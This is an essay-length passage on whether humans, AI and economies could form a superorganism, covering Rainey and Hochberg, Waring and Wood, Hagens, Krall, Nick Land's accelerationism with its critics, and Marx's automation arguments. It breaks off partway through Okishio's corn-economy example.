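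Mixed communities were still present after 35 rounds. When the researchers instead chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over everywhere. So selection among communities can overcome selection among the cells inside them. But the researchers had to wall the communities off from one another and control which died and which reproduced, an arrangement Rainey calls "scaffolding". He expects that bacteria kept this way would eventually evolve ways to maintain the partnership unaided. Computer models support him, but the bacteria in this experiment did not get that far.

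### Culture instead of genes

Tim Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, both at the University of Maine, think that humans are partway through a major evolutionary transition. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* (*BioScience*, 2025), they argue that culture is replacing genes as our main system of inheritance, and that groups are replacing individuals as the main units of selection.

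They explain why culture can change faster with a version of the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict the effects of selection:

ΔZ = h²S/G.

Here ΔZ is the change in a trait per unit of time, h² is the share of its variation that is inherited, S measures how far those who pass it on differ from the average, and G is the time between generations. If S is 10 percent and h² is one half, a trait with a genetic generation of 25 years changes by 0.2 percent a year. With the same S and h², a habit that people copy from one another once a year changes by 5 percent a year. Waring and Wood think h² and S can also be higher for culture, because teachers correct mistakes and learners choose successful people to imitate.

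They then propose two measures of how far the transition has gone. The first is the proportion of inherited differences between people that comes from culture rather than genes. The second is the proportion of differences in fitness, roughly success in surviving and reproducing, that comes from belonging to different groups. In a completed transition, both would approach 1, and groups would also control reproduction.

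Waring and Wood judge that humanity has recently entered the last of three stages but is far from the end of it. They base this mainly on examples rather than calculated values of the two measures. Some of the examples are persuasive. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies whom natural selection would once have eliminated, and they require hospitals, training and other things no individual could provide. Early farming made many people less healthy, yet farming states spread across most of the world because they were better organised and better armed.

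There is strong evidence that culture often solves problems before genes can respond, but much weaker evidence that groups are becoming organisms, since fast cultural change can just as easily weaken groups. For example, someone in Peru can learn a Korean recipe from a video without joining a Korean group or having Korean parents. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) discusses a related objection from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, that people learn from many others at once, so most cultural traits have no clear line of descent. Even if Waring and Wood are right, their mechanism is competition between groups, which would tend to produce several superorganisms rather than a united humanity.

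### Humans and AI as one individual

In 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg asked in the journal *PNAS* whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. Bownds (2025) reprints their opening paragraphs in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* The paragraphs describe a global AI that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function". People would reproduce and supply energy, while AI would coordinate what they know and do.

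Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get, in the way people and AI systems learn from each other, and in people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions. These developments are real, but they are evidence of interdependence, and the further claim that humanity is becoming a single organism is conjecture. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes the idea as "still speculative".

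Rainey (2026) develops the idea further in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, which proposes that a lineage might produce its own future partner. He defines an autogenic transition as one in which something a lineage has made becomes a reliable part of what parents pass on to offspring, so that the combination evolves as a unit. There are partial precedents. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have become independent lineages that spread from one animal to another, so an organism's own tissue can give rise to a new evolving population. In laboratory experiments, mutant cells that first exploited a group of microbes have become part of how the group reproduces.

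Rainey sees three routes by which humans and AI might combine:

1. AI systems persist and improve without reproducing, and change which people have children. This alters human evolution, but the human–AI combination does not reproduce.
2. AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve, and then form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of the eukaryotic cell did. The combination can reproduce if the partners' reproduction becomes linked.
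3. Children inherit AI systems shaped by their parents' use of them. The combination then reproduces whenever people do, even though the AI can't copy itself.

Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. The first, which is closest to today's AI and to the global system in the *PNAS* article, largely falls short of full evolutionary individuality, though he allows a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only together with a particular AI system. His later paper therefore makes it harder to regard a single global AI as the centre of a new organism, however much people come to depend on it.

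The third route requires little technology. Rainey's original example was a law that every child must receive a device containing software copied from the parents' devices. But AI changes much faster than human generations do, so a system inherited at birth would be obsolete by the time the child grew up. In practice a few companies update millions of people's systems at once, so a child's AI will probably resemble a classmate's more than the one the child's parents used thirty years earlier. Personal data might survive each update, but selection could still act only as fast as humans reproduce, and forty generations take about a thousand years.

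Rainey and Hochberg differ in tone about what a successful transition would mean for people. Hochberg says it need not be threatening, since many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable organisation. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect us. His warning seems to fit the biology better, because stability at the higher level benefits the whole, and selection preserves the parts only so far as they contribute to the whole.

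### The problem of a population of one

Natural selection can't act on humanity as it does on bees or beehives, because there is only one humanity, with no parents, offspring or rivals of its own kind. If the whole world adopted an excellent way of keeping the peace, it might last, but there would be no other humanities for ours to replace.

Critics of Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, including the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle, raised the same problem about the Earth. Doolittle later became more sympathetic and argued that selection could work through persistence alone, because the things that last longest are the ones that remain. In an earlier draft of his 2026 paper, Rainey accepted that persistence can filter systems in this way but denied that it can substitute for reproduction. A granite boulder outlasts a sandstone one, but it has no descendants in which improvements could accumulate. Unlike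 a boulder, an AI system can improve through retraining, but retraining still doesn't create a population of human–AI combinations for selection to act on.

A defender of the Darwinian claim therefore has to look for smaller units, such as states. States vary and compete, and they sometimes reproduce. Between about 750 and 550 BC, Greek cities founded well over a hundred colonies, many of which kept the mother city's cults and dialect. But successful states more often grow than reproduce. By 221 BC, the Chinese state of Qin had conquered its six main rivals and absorbed them into a single state.

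This matters because growth is a poor substitute for reproduction. The biologist Daniel McShea, whom Nejad Kourki quotes, argues that complex adaptations need many offspring, so that selection can act on many variations in parallel. Human societies produce few offspring, and slowly. Sterelny observes that a large tree isn't fitter just because it has more cells. Nejad Kourki concludes that societies may undergo major changes without becoming evolutionary individuals, and that relaxing the requirement of reproduction makes the theory much less able to explain how adaptations arise.

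Firms are a better candidate because there are many of them, they fail often, and employees who leave to start their own companies take habits and knowledge with them. The economist Steven Klepper found that leading firms in the early American car industry produced more spin-offs than others, and those spin-offs tended to do better than other newcomers. This looks much like inheritance, though founders also learn from other people and invent new methods.

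AI could make the resemblance closer. To copy itself, a company must now train new people in routines that nobody has fully written down. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, suggests that AI agents could learn these routines from their human colleagues. The firm could then copy the agents and hire people to work with them, producing a new organisation much like the old one. Firms that copied themselves well would become more common. Rainey adds that such firms would tend to select and keep employees who comply with the AI's routines.

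This mechanism is clear but so far only theoretical. An owner would have good reasons to keep the copies as branches of one company. Headquarters could then update every branch at once, which would remove the differences that selection depends on, and the company would be growing like Qin. Rivals could also buy or imitate a useful routine without descending from the firm that invented it.

The best reply to the population-of-one objection is that an organism doesn't need living rivals. The last dodo was still an organism, because selection had shaped its ancestors when there were many of them. Selection among many human–AI organisations might likewise produce some highly integrated ones, and one of these might then absorb or outlast the rest. If software let organisations reproduce every few weeks, they could go through more generations in a century than states have in all of history.

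The reply shows that a world superorganism is possible in principle. But the argument requires a long period of competition among reproducing organisations, which has not happened yet, and it doesn't explain what would hold the winner together afterwards. With no rivals left, a faction that enriched itself at the expense of the whole could spread, because there would be no healthier competitor to defeat the winner. The winner would have to rely on good government to prevent this.

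### Cells cannot resign

McShea argues that people's overlapping memberships undermine the neat hierarchy that major transitions require. A nurse in Brussels may belong to a hospital, a trade union, a church, a city, a country and the European Union, and can leave most of them, whereas a liver cell belongs to one liver and can't move to another. Szathmáry, whom Waring and Wood cite, thinks human groups are too short-lived for a transition in the purely biological sense.

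Members' ability to leave also limits how far a group can sacrifice them. If a firm treats its staff as disposable, the way a body treats skin cells, they can resign and take what they know to a competitor. According to *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, the most important threshold in insects and other animals is an irreversible physical commitment to a helping role. Worker ants in some species have no ovaries and so can't become queens, whereas a human soldier can go home and start a family.

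Some societies have tried to stop people from leaving. Serfs could not lawfully leave their lord's land, and the Soviet Union rarely let its citizens emigrate. Rainey's thought experiment about a fraternal human transition requires even stricter rules, under which people could neither move between groups nor have children with outsiders. He considers this essentially science fiction, because individuals would be under such strong pressure to defect that the rules would need continual enforcement from outside.

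People can't easily leave the world economy, however. Few of us could make our own medicine, or even a pencil, without materials and skills from thousands of strangers. So the objection that members can leave is strong against firms, fairly strong against states, and weak against the global system. The population objection, though, is strongest against the global system. A Darwinian superorganism would have to be one of many and very hard to leave, and no modern human group is clearly both.

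### The economic superorganism

Nate Hagens, an American energy analyst who used to work in finance, avoids both objections because he defines the superorganism by what it does. In *Economics for the Future* (2020), he argued that billions of people and firms pursuing income together behave like one organism that consumes huge amounts of energy, though nobody is in charge of it. Households want higher incomes, firms want profits, and governments and banks make commitments that depend on growth. They all have reasons to expand, which generally takes energy.

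Hagens illustrates the scale with a barrel of oil, which contains about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of energy. A person doing physical work delivers perhaps 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day, so the barrel holds as much energy as a person delivers in about eleven years, at 250 working days a year. After allowing for the energy that engines waste as heat, he estimates that a barrel replaces roughly four and a half years of labour. The world burns the equivalent of about 100 billion barrels of coal, oil and gas a year, which by this estimate matches the labour of an extra 450 billion workers.

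Hagens expects this to end badly, or at least uncomfortably. Fossil fuels are finite, burning them damages the climate, and borrowing can hide the rising cost of energy only temporarily. He predicts a "Great Simplification", in which people have to live with less energy and fewer goods, and he worries that AI will speed up extraction before then. His argument is a useful corrective to Heylighen and Wright, since a system can be highly integrated without being wise. There has also been only one global economy, so selection has had no chance to weed out those that destroy themselves.

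In *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, the economist Lisi Krall (2023) argues that the same system began much earlier, with the farming of grain about 10,000 years ago. People could store grain, so they grew as much as possible in case the next harvest failed. The surplus fed more people and freed some of them for specialised work, which made everyone more dependent on the system and led to still more farming. She regards global capitalism as a more elaborate form of this loop, with fossil fuels temporarily removing the limits on it.

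Krall's best evidence is that ants and termites that farm fungus also developed large populations and an elaborate division of labour. They did this without human culture, so she suspects that farming itself pushes social species towards both. The comparison is suggestive, but many ants and termites that don't farm also live in large, specialised colonies. Krall thinks an economic system can shape its members' lives so thoroughly that their intelligence and culture end up serving it, but she says that humans are not superorganisms in the way that insects are.

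Hagens and Krall are right that growth reinforces itself, but this doesn't settle whether it must end in collapse. Britain's economy was about 40 percent larger in 2023 than in 2000, while its energy use was more than a quarter lower. Some of that difference came from importing goods made with other countries' energy, but much of it came from greater efficiency and a shift toward services. Worldwide, energy use has continued to rise because economic growth has outpaced gains in efficiency. Solar power weakens the argument from scarce fuel, but not the argument from damage to other species, since people could also use clean energy to clear forests.

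## Nick Land's view that capitalism is itself an artificial intelligence

Hagens and Krall describe an economy that grows with nobody in charge and no mind of its own. The English philosopher Nick Land (born 1962) also thinks nobody is in charge, but he believes the economy is turning into a mind. In a 2017 interview that Tuomas quotes in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (2022), Land said that capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process.

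Land seems to mean almost literally that capitalism is an artificial intelligence. In his account, capital (wealth that people put to work to make more wealth) has been assembling an intelligence for about five hundred years, using human labour and greed as materials, and what engineers call AI is the latest part of it. Most people who expect superintelligence imagine instead that some company or government will build it and then try to control it.

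### "Accelerate the process"

Land started from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They described capitalism as a force of "deterritorialisation", meaning that it loosens things from their fixed places and customs. A medieval peasant, for example, belonged to a manor and owed its lord a set number of days' work a year. Capitalism let anyone with money buy the manor's land and hire the peasant as a worker. In the passage that accelerationists quote most, Deleuze and Guattari ask whether revolutionaries should pull their countries out of the world market or go further into it. They lean toward going further, and borrow Friedrich Nietzsche's phrase "accelerate the process".

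Deleuze and Guattari hedged this a good deal. They thought capitalism keeps rebuilding what it dissolves, because it needs families to raise workers and states to keep order. By 1980 they were warning that deterritorialisation could end badly, and Tuomas notes that Land dismissed these warnings. Vincent Lê's *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?* (2018) explains that for Deleuze and Guattari, complete dissolution is a limit that capitalism approaches but never reaches, whereas Land thinks capitalism will reach it and humanity will not survive.

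In the 1990s Land taught at the University of Warwick, where he and the philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed philosophy with rave music, science fiction and amphetamines. His essays from those years, collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), are lurid and sometimes funny, and it is often hard to tell what he is claiming from what he wrote for effect. The best-known sentence, from "Machinic Desire" (1993), describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" that has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity.

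Earlier in the same essay, Land takes from Moravec the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's suggestion that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals. Carbon molecules began as parts of the crystals' copying machinery, gradually did more of the copying, and finally managed without any clay. Few chemists accept the theory now, but it illustrates Land's view that people, like the clay, will be replaced by something that began as part of their own machinery.

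Land presented "Meltdown" at a Warwick conference in 1994, according to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). The essay describes history since the Renaissance as the capture of the Earth by a "technocapital singularity". In Land's account, trade and machinery speed each other up, social order crumbles, and politicians try to regain control as markets learn to manufacture intelligence. He concludes that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

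### What began as a means

Twenty years later, Land restated the theory in calmer prose in the essay "Teleoplexy" (2014). He coined the term from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose, to describe what happens when something that began as a means becomes the end.

Berkshire Hathaway is a small example. It began as a group of New England textile mills. When cloth stopped being profitable, Warren Buffett moved the money into insurance and other businesses, and in 1985 he closed the last mills. The company had existed to make cloth, but it did much better after it left that business.

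The development of graphics cards is a larger example and closer to Land's subject. From the 1990s onward, people who wanted better-looking video games paid for rapid improvements in these cards. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two of them to train AlexNet, a neural network that won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its win led much of the field to switch to neural networks. The players had been paying for AI research without knowing it, and Land would say that their games were a means to developing AI.

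This resembles the teleology of Kant and Hegel, except that nobody planned the outcome and it wasn't there at the start. In "Meltdown", Land uses "teleonomy", the biologists' word for apparent purpose that arises without anyone intending it, as in the structure of an eye. His remarks about invasion from the future, which he has repeated recently, suggest something much stranger, and the theory is easier to defend without them.

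He gives his plainest statement of the mechanism in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). A thermostat works by negative feedback, because it corrects any drift from a set temperature. Capitalism works by positive feedback, so each change produces more change in the same direction. Together with the earlier essays, this gives an argument in five steps:

1. Commerce pays for technology, and technology extends commerce.
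2. The two therefore form a loop that strengthens itself.
3. A loop that strengthens itself comes to serve only its own growth.
4. Prices and investment already work as an intelligence spread across the whole economy.
5. Artificial intelligence is therefore the mature form of capital, and people are its temporary hosts.

### Feedback that runs out

Commerce and technology feed each other, as the graphics cards show, but governments have often paid for the early stages. In 1962 the American government bought nearly every integrated circuit the industry produced, largely for missiles and spacecraft. Private companies began buying them in large numbers only after prices had fallen. Land could reply that rivalry between states is part of the same loop, and "Meltdown" does mention an arms race between deregulation and the state. But "capital" is a rather loose name for a loop that includes armies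 and taxation.

A bigger problem is that positive feedback doesn't have to run away. Suppose that an extra dollar of trade pays for technology that brings in *g* further dollars of trade, and that each of those dollars does the same. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If *g* is one half, the total comes to two dollars and the effect dies out. The total grows without limit only if *g* stays at 1 or above. In practice, something usually pushes *g* down. For example, a microphone held too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl, but the howl stops getting louder once the amplifier reaches full power.

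There are signs of this in technology. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because firms kept hiring researchers, but the firms would eventually have run out of people to hire. If AI systems can do the research, a firm can buy research capacity as easily as it buys chips, and *g* could rise again. This is probably the best argument for Land's second step. Tuomas raises a different limit, that climate change could disrupt the economy before any singularity.

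"Meltdown" contains one fairly precise schedule, a list of ten dates at which history passes a threshold: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps start at 256 years and halve each time, so if the halving continues, infinitely many further thresholds fit in before 2012. The version of Kurzweil's equation in which growth rises with the square of the level has the same pattern. Land calls his curve "logistic", but a logistic curve flattens out, which is the opposite of what he needs. He doesn't say what happened in 1884, and he seems to have worked out the dates by arithmetic.

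Humanity survived 2012, contrary to the schedule in "Meltdown", but that essay is half science fiction. In "Circuitries", another essay from the early 1990s, Land guessed more soberly that machines might need a few decades to overtake biological intelligence. By 2011 he had written a blog post titled "2035, Probably Earlier". These guesses were much better than the schedule, and few philosophers at the time were making any. But someone could have made these forecasts about AI without believing anything unusual about capital.

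### Who benefits from the growth?

Something can grow by feeding on its own growth and still serve an outside purpose. Yeast multiplies in dough, and then the baker bakes the dough to make bread. To show that capital serves only its own growth, Land has to show that nobody uses that growth for another purpose, as the baker uses the yeast's.

Land's argument relies on competition. In "Meltdown" he says that investors benefit from the system only by maximising profit like everyone else. A factory owner who spends the profits on racehorses will eventually fall behind one who spends them on machines. He does not think greed explains the behaviour of the very rich, since someone trying to double ten billion dollars can hardly need the money. He also thinks ownership has become a formality. A nurse whose pension fund holds shares in two thousand companies, for example, has no real say in any of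 them.

These pressures are real, but owners still take a great deal of money out of their companies. Between 2003 and 2012, large American companies paid out about 91 percent of their profits as dividends and share buybacks, according to the economist William Lazonick. The recipients reinvested some of the money and spent some of it on houses and holidays. Governments also constrain investment. In July 2021 China barred companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, partly to reduce the cost of raising children, and the biggest firms lost more than half their market value within days. This example is awkward for Land, who moved to China around the turn of the century and has praised its mixture of communism and capitalism as an unmatched engine of development.

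Land and his most influential reader, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, disagree mainly about the role of buyers. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" and lists him among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Andreessen agrees with Land that technology and markets drive each other upward without limit, but he calls the machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and insists that it works for us.

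Andreessen argues that competition forces firms to pass most of their gains on to customers. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created. This is good evidence about the past, but firms needed people as workers and customers throughout the period Nordhaus studied. Land, who wrote in "Meltdown" that "intelligent infections tend their hosts," would expect capital to treat people well for as long as it needs them.

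Andreessen's manifesto claims that human wants are infinite, so there will always be more to produce. But producers respond only to wants that people can pay for. If machines did all the work, most people would have nothing to sell, and they would depend on owning shares or on a government that taxed shareholders. Andreessen could still be right, but his optimism would then depend on property law and taxation, neither of which is guaranteed by the techno-capital machine he admires.

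*The no-human future* (Lê, 2026), an essay for *Aeon*, argues that Andreessen and the effective accelerationists have misread Land, as have the white supremacists who use "accelerationism" to mean hastening a race war. Lê wrote most of *Unknown Lands* (2025), his full-length study of Land's philosophy, in 2017 and 2018, according to *Land Down Under* (Hurst, 2026). In Lê's reading, Land's one aim has always been to attack the human habit of treating ourselves as the centre of reality. Around 1988 Land thought a revolution against capitalism would do this. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, by producing an intelligence that made ours look small.

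Land does not share Andreessen's optimism. In an October 2025 interview with Sobchak, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, he said that acceleration "isn't progress" and compared it to entropy at high speed. He dismissed optimism and pessimism as emotional categories that don't apply. He said people can't command the process and can only "move with it."

### Can a market think?

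The best case for calling a market intelligent comes from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist who didn't share Land's other views. In a 1945 essay he described what happens when tin becomes scarce. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal, and they don't need to know. Together they solve a problem that no planner could have solved as quickly.

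The price of a share depends on what buyers think the company will earn, so a stock market continually estimates which technologies will be profitable and directs money accordingly. Land writes in "Machinic Desire" that markets are the "immanent intelligence" of the productive system. He says that removing markets to free the economy would be like removing someone's cortex to free them from false beliefs.

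If intelligence means solving problems, a market has some. But Land's view also requires capital to be an agent that pursues aims across changing circumstances, and Hayek's tin example doesn't support this. The manufacturers have aims, but the tin market doesn't, and it would disappear without resisting if people stopped wanting tin. In the financial crisis of 2008, officials and bankers had to rescue the markets.

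Land's best defence is his concept of "teleonomy", goal-directedness that arises without a designer. Natural selection has no aims, yet it produces animals that do, and competition might likewise produce firms and machines that single-mindedly pursue growth. This is plausible for firms but much less so for capital as a whole. Selection needs a population of competing variants, and there is only one global capital, just as there would be only one world superorganism. The argument therefore supports, at most, the existence of many growth-seeking organisations with conflicting aims, each willing to ruin the others, which is a poor basis for calling capital a single agent.

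Even if all of this worked, we would still need a reason to think that AI is what capital becomes. Companies build AI systems because they expect to profit from them, but that makes AI a product of capital, as railways were. A superintelligence might have aims unrelated to profit. It might also plan production so well that nobody needed prices, in which case the mature form of capital would have abolished the market. An essay in *Compact* points to a related weakness. Land thinks history ends with the replacement of humanity, but a drive that only repeats itself can continue forever without reaching its end point. If capital really "grows in order to grow", as Land says, there is no particular reason to expect its growth to lead to any final outcome.

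### The people in the machine

Ray Brassier, a philosopher who studied under Land and co-edited his collected essays, thinks Land has mistaken capitalism, which is thoroughly human, for something inhuman. Lê's 2018 article collects Brassier's criticisms from talks and interviews. Brassier grants that global capitalism looks impersonal, but he says it depends on the "banal personal and psychological traits" of traders, managers, workers and shoppers, whom he calls an "indispensable support system". If they lost interest in getting richer, he argues, no alien intelligence would remain to carry on without them.

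Land had more or less answered this in "Meltdown", where he says that capital keeps its human characteristics only as a "symptom of underdevelopment". On this view, capital depends on people only at an early stage, so that dependence doesn't define it. He can also point to finance, where programs now carry out most trading in American shares.

Those programs also show that the change is far from complete. On 6 May 2010, automated selling helped to push the Dow Jones index down by about 9 percent before it recovered most of the loss within minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded for one cent. The exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades, and regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too fast. In Land's terms, these pauses are a thermostat that people installed. In replying to Brassier, Land turns his description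 of capitalism into a prediction about it, and for now Brassier's description is more accurate.

Brassier also asks how Land could know any of this. Land treats human thought as a distortion of reality, produced by processes it can't grasp, so it is unclear why his own thoughts about capital should be an exception. A Landian could reply that the theory is part of the process and doesn't need to represent it correctly. "Meltdown" says that the final test of an infection is how efficiently it spreads. But by that standard, an advertising jingle that spreads as efficiently as a theory is just as good. It would be more sensible to drop the attack on human knowledge, since the five steps don't require it and anyone can check them against economic history.

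### Has capitalism run out of ideas?

Alex Williams, a British theorist who wanted to turn technology to post-capitalist ends, criticized Land in *Escape Velocities* (2013). One of his objections was that Deleuze and Guattari had said capitalism both dissolves social structures and rebuilds them, and Land had ignored the rebuilding. In the 1980s, for example, Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan deregulated markets while promoting traditional families and religious values. Land can reply that he counts everything of this sort as a brake on capital, and allows that brakes can work for a while. But capitalism depends on some of the things he calls brakes. Investors need courts to enforce contracts, and firms need somebody to bring up the next generation of workers, so capitalism would stop if it destroyed these.

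Williams also wrote that capitalist innovation had "run dry", leaving only slightly better gadgets. On this point, later events support Land. Williams published the claim in June 2013, less than a year after AlexNet, and commercial firms went on to build AI systems far more capable than any that existed then.

Williams takes another argument from the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani. Computers work in separate steps and round off their numbers, while nature is continuous, and in a complex system a tiny rounding error can grow into a huge difference. Negarestani concluded that computation could not drive the kind of runaway that Land imagines. The argument explains why nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead, but it doesn't rule out computers becoming very capable. A Landian can reply that an AI system doesn't have to simulate nature perfectly to outdo people, who can't simulate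 it perfectly either.

Williams's best objection is that Land confuses speed with acceleration. He says society may be moving fast, but only in the direction of making more money, so it never reaches anything new. Land answers that there is no other direction. In his 2017 essay he writes that anything able to keep feeding acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital", which rules out any left-wing version in advance. But this defines capital as whatever keeps feeding acceleration. If a socialist state built a superintelligence next year, Land could call it capital and keep his theory, because the theory doesn't predict who will build what.

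### What would count against the theory

Negarestani returned to the subject in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), where he harshly accuses Land of treating every objection as a symptom of human panic, so that nobody has to answer it. The complaint is fair. In the 2017 essay, Land treats the wish to do something about acceleration as a sign that acceleration has already overwhelmed us. He can then call any successful slowdown temporary and take any failure to slow acceleration as confirmation of his view.

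His politics suggest that he doesn't quite believe this. Since about 2012 Land has been a leading figure in neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement, and has favoured the blogger Curtis Yarvin's proposal that companies should own and run states. According to Lê, Land thinks elected politicians sacrifice long-term innovation to the wishes of voters, and that a company that owned a country wouldn't have to. So he thinks voters can slow capital down, perhaps for generations. If they can, their choices matter a good deal, and Land would need a further argument to show that they could only delay the outcome.

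Some testable predictions still follow from Land's view. One is that attempts to restrain AI should keep failing, because whoever restrains it loses to someone who doesn't. If the main powers agreed to limit AI and kept to the agreement for fifty years without anyone overtaking them, most people would reasonably conclude that Land was wrong.

Existing data allow another, quicker test. In 1937 John von Neumann presented a model of an economy that grows as fast as possible, in which households receive only what they need to keep working and everything else goes back into production. If capital served only its own growth, the actual economy should be moving toward this model, with people consuming a shrinking share of output. But investment took up about a quarter of world output in both the 1970s and the early 2020s. China has come closest to the model, with investment above 40 percent of output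 for most of the past two decades, but its government arranged much of that through state banks and cheap credit. Land could answer that the shift will come suddenly, once machines no longer need people. He may be right, but then the past five centuries provide very little evidence about whether it will happen.

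## The Marxist argument that automation ends capitalism

Karl Marx thought that capitalism keeps replacing people with machines. He expected capital to undermine itself this way, because he believed that profit comes from the labour that machines displace. Nick Land took the idea that machines keep replacing people from Marx but reversed the conclusion, so that capital survives and the workers disappear.

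Marx argued in two ways that automation would end capitalism. In notebooks from 1857–58, he claimed that knowledge built into machines would become the main source of wealth, so it would no longer make sense to measure wealth by hours of work. In manuscripts from the 1860s, he claimed that the rate of profit falls as owners spend more on machines and less on wages. If either argument is sound, a superintelligence that could do every job would end capitalism rather than be its mature form.

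### Knowledge built into machines

The notebooks are now known as the *Grundrisse* ("outlines"), and the pages on how machinery changes what workers do as *The Fragment on Machines*. A weaver at a hand loom guides the tool, and the cloth depends on her skill. In an automated mill, a machine built using scientific knowledge does most of the work, and the worker stands beside it as a "watchman and regulator". Marx called the knowledge built into the machine the "general intellect", a phrase he wrote in English. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces the phrase to British campaigns for popular education in the 1820s.

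Marx then reasons roughly as follows. Under capitalism, goods exchange according to the labour time they take to produce, and owners profit from the hours people work beyond those that cover their wages. Competition makes every owner try to cut labour time. As production relies more on science, output depends less on how long anyone works. Capitalism therefore keeps reducing labour time, even though labour time remains its "sole measure and source of wealth". Marx concludes that labour time must eventually stop being the measure, and that "production based on exchange value breaks down". Free time would then be the real measure of wealth. He quotes an anonymous 1821 pamphlet's claim that a nation is truly wealthy when people work six hours a day instead of twelve.

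Software makes the first part of this argument easy to believe. Ten people might spend a year writing a program that serves a hundred users or a hundred million, so the hours they worked are a poor guide to how useful it is.

But labour time can determine prices even if it measures usefulness poorly. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, argues that Marx had not yet clearly separated labour as the activity that makes a particular useful thing from labour as the source of exchange value. A loom that takes 1,000 hours to build and weaves cloth for 10,000 shirts before it wears out adds six minutes of labour to each shirt. If better looms reduce the total labour in a shirt from two hours to ten minutes, shirts become cheaper, which is consistent with Marx's theory of value.

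Heinrich also explains why Marx was so quick to conclude that capitalism would collapse. A world economic crisis had begun in 1857, and Marx expected a revolution to follow. The crisis soon passed, and capitalism came out of it stronger. Ten years later, in the first volume of *Capital*, Marx treated the same "contradiction" as a riddle about why owners who care only about exchange value keep lowering it. His simple answer was that cheaper production leaves them with a larger surplus.

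I think Heinrich is right about the economics. The *Fragment* is better as an argument that society could turn higher productivity into free time, which leaves open whether it will.

### Why profits should fall

The second argument comes from *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels edited and published in 1894, after Marx's death. It needs three quantities:

- c, constant capital, is what owners spend on machines and materials. Marx held that these pass on their own value to the product and add nothing more.
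- v, variable capital, is what owners spend on wages.
- s, surplus value, is the value that workers add beyond their wages.

The rate of profit is the surplus divided by everything the owner has spent:

s/(c + v) = (s/v) ÷ (c/v + 1).

Marx called c/v, the ratio of spending on machinery and materials to spending on wages, the organic composition of capital. It rises as machines replace workers. Suppose that s/v, the ratio of surplus value to wages, stays at 1, so that people work half the day for themselves and half for the owner. The rate of profit, s/(c + v), is then 50 percent when c/v is 1, 20 percent when it is 4, and 10 percent when it is 9. With full automation v is zero, so s is zero too, and there seems to be no profit.

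The first owner to install a new machine can undercut the others and earn more than they do. The others then have to buy the machine too, the price of the product falls, and they all end up with less labour for each pound they have invested, which none of them wanted. Marx's theory therefore describes a process that produces an outcome the people involved are not aiming at, which a theory of history needs.

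Total profit can still grow. In one of Marx's examples, the wage bill rises from two million to three million while constant capital rises from four million to fifteen million. If surplus value equals wages (s/v = 1), total profit goes up by half, but the rate of profit drops from 33 percent to 17 percent. Marx called the fall a tendency because other changes, such as cheaper machinery, can offset it.

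This arithmetic holds s/v fixed. But the machines are meant to make workers more productive, and more productive workers need less of the day to produce what their wages buy.

### A corn economy

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio showed how much depends on that assumption. His theorem covers an economy with any number of industries, but a farm that grows corn from corn illustrates it. To produce one unit of corn, the farmer first uses 0.5 units as seed and feed and pays 0.25 units in wages. A new method uses 0.6 units of seed and feed but requires only 0.1 units in wages, because it takes fewer hours of work at the same hourly pay. A third method needs no workers.

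| Method | Corn used | Wages | Left over | c/v | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 33% |
| New | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 6 | 43% |
| No workers | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 | – | 54% |

When the farmer switches to the new method, c/v triples and the rate of profit rises. Marx's formula still holds, but s/v has risen from 1 to 3. No farmer would switch to a method that costs more than the old one, which costs 0.75 units, so the rate of profit cannot fall below 33 percent as long as hourly pay buys the same amount of corn.

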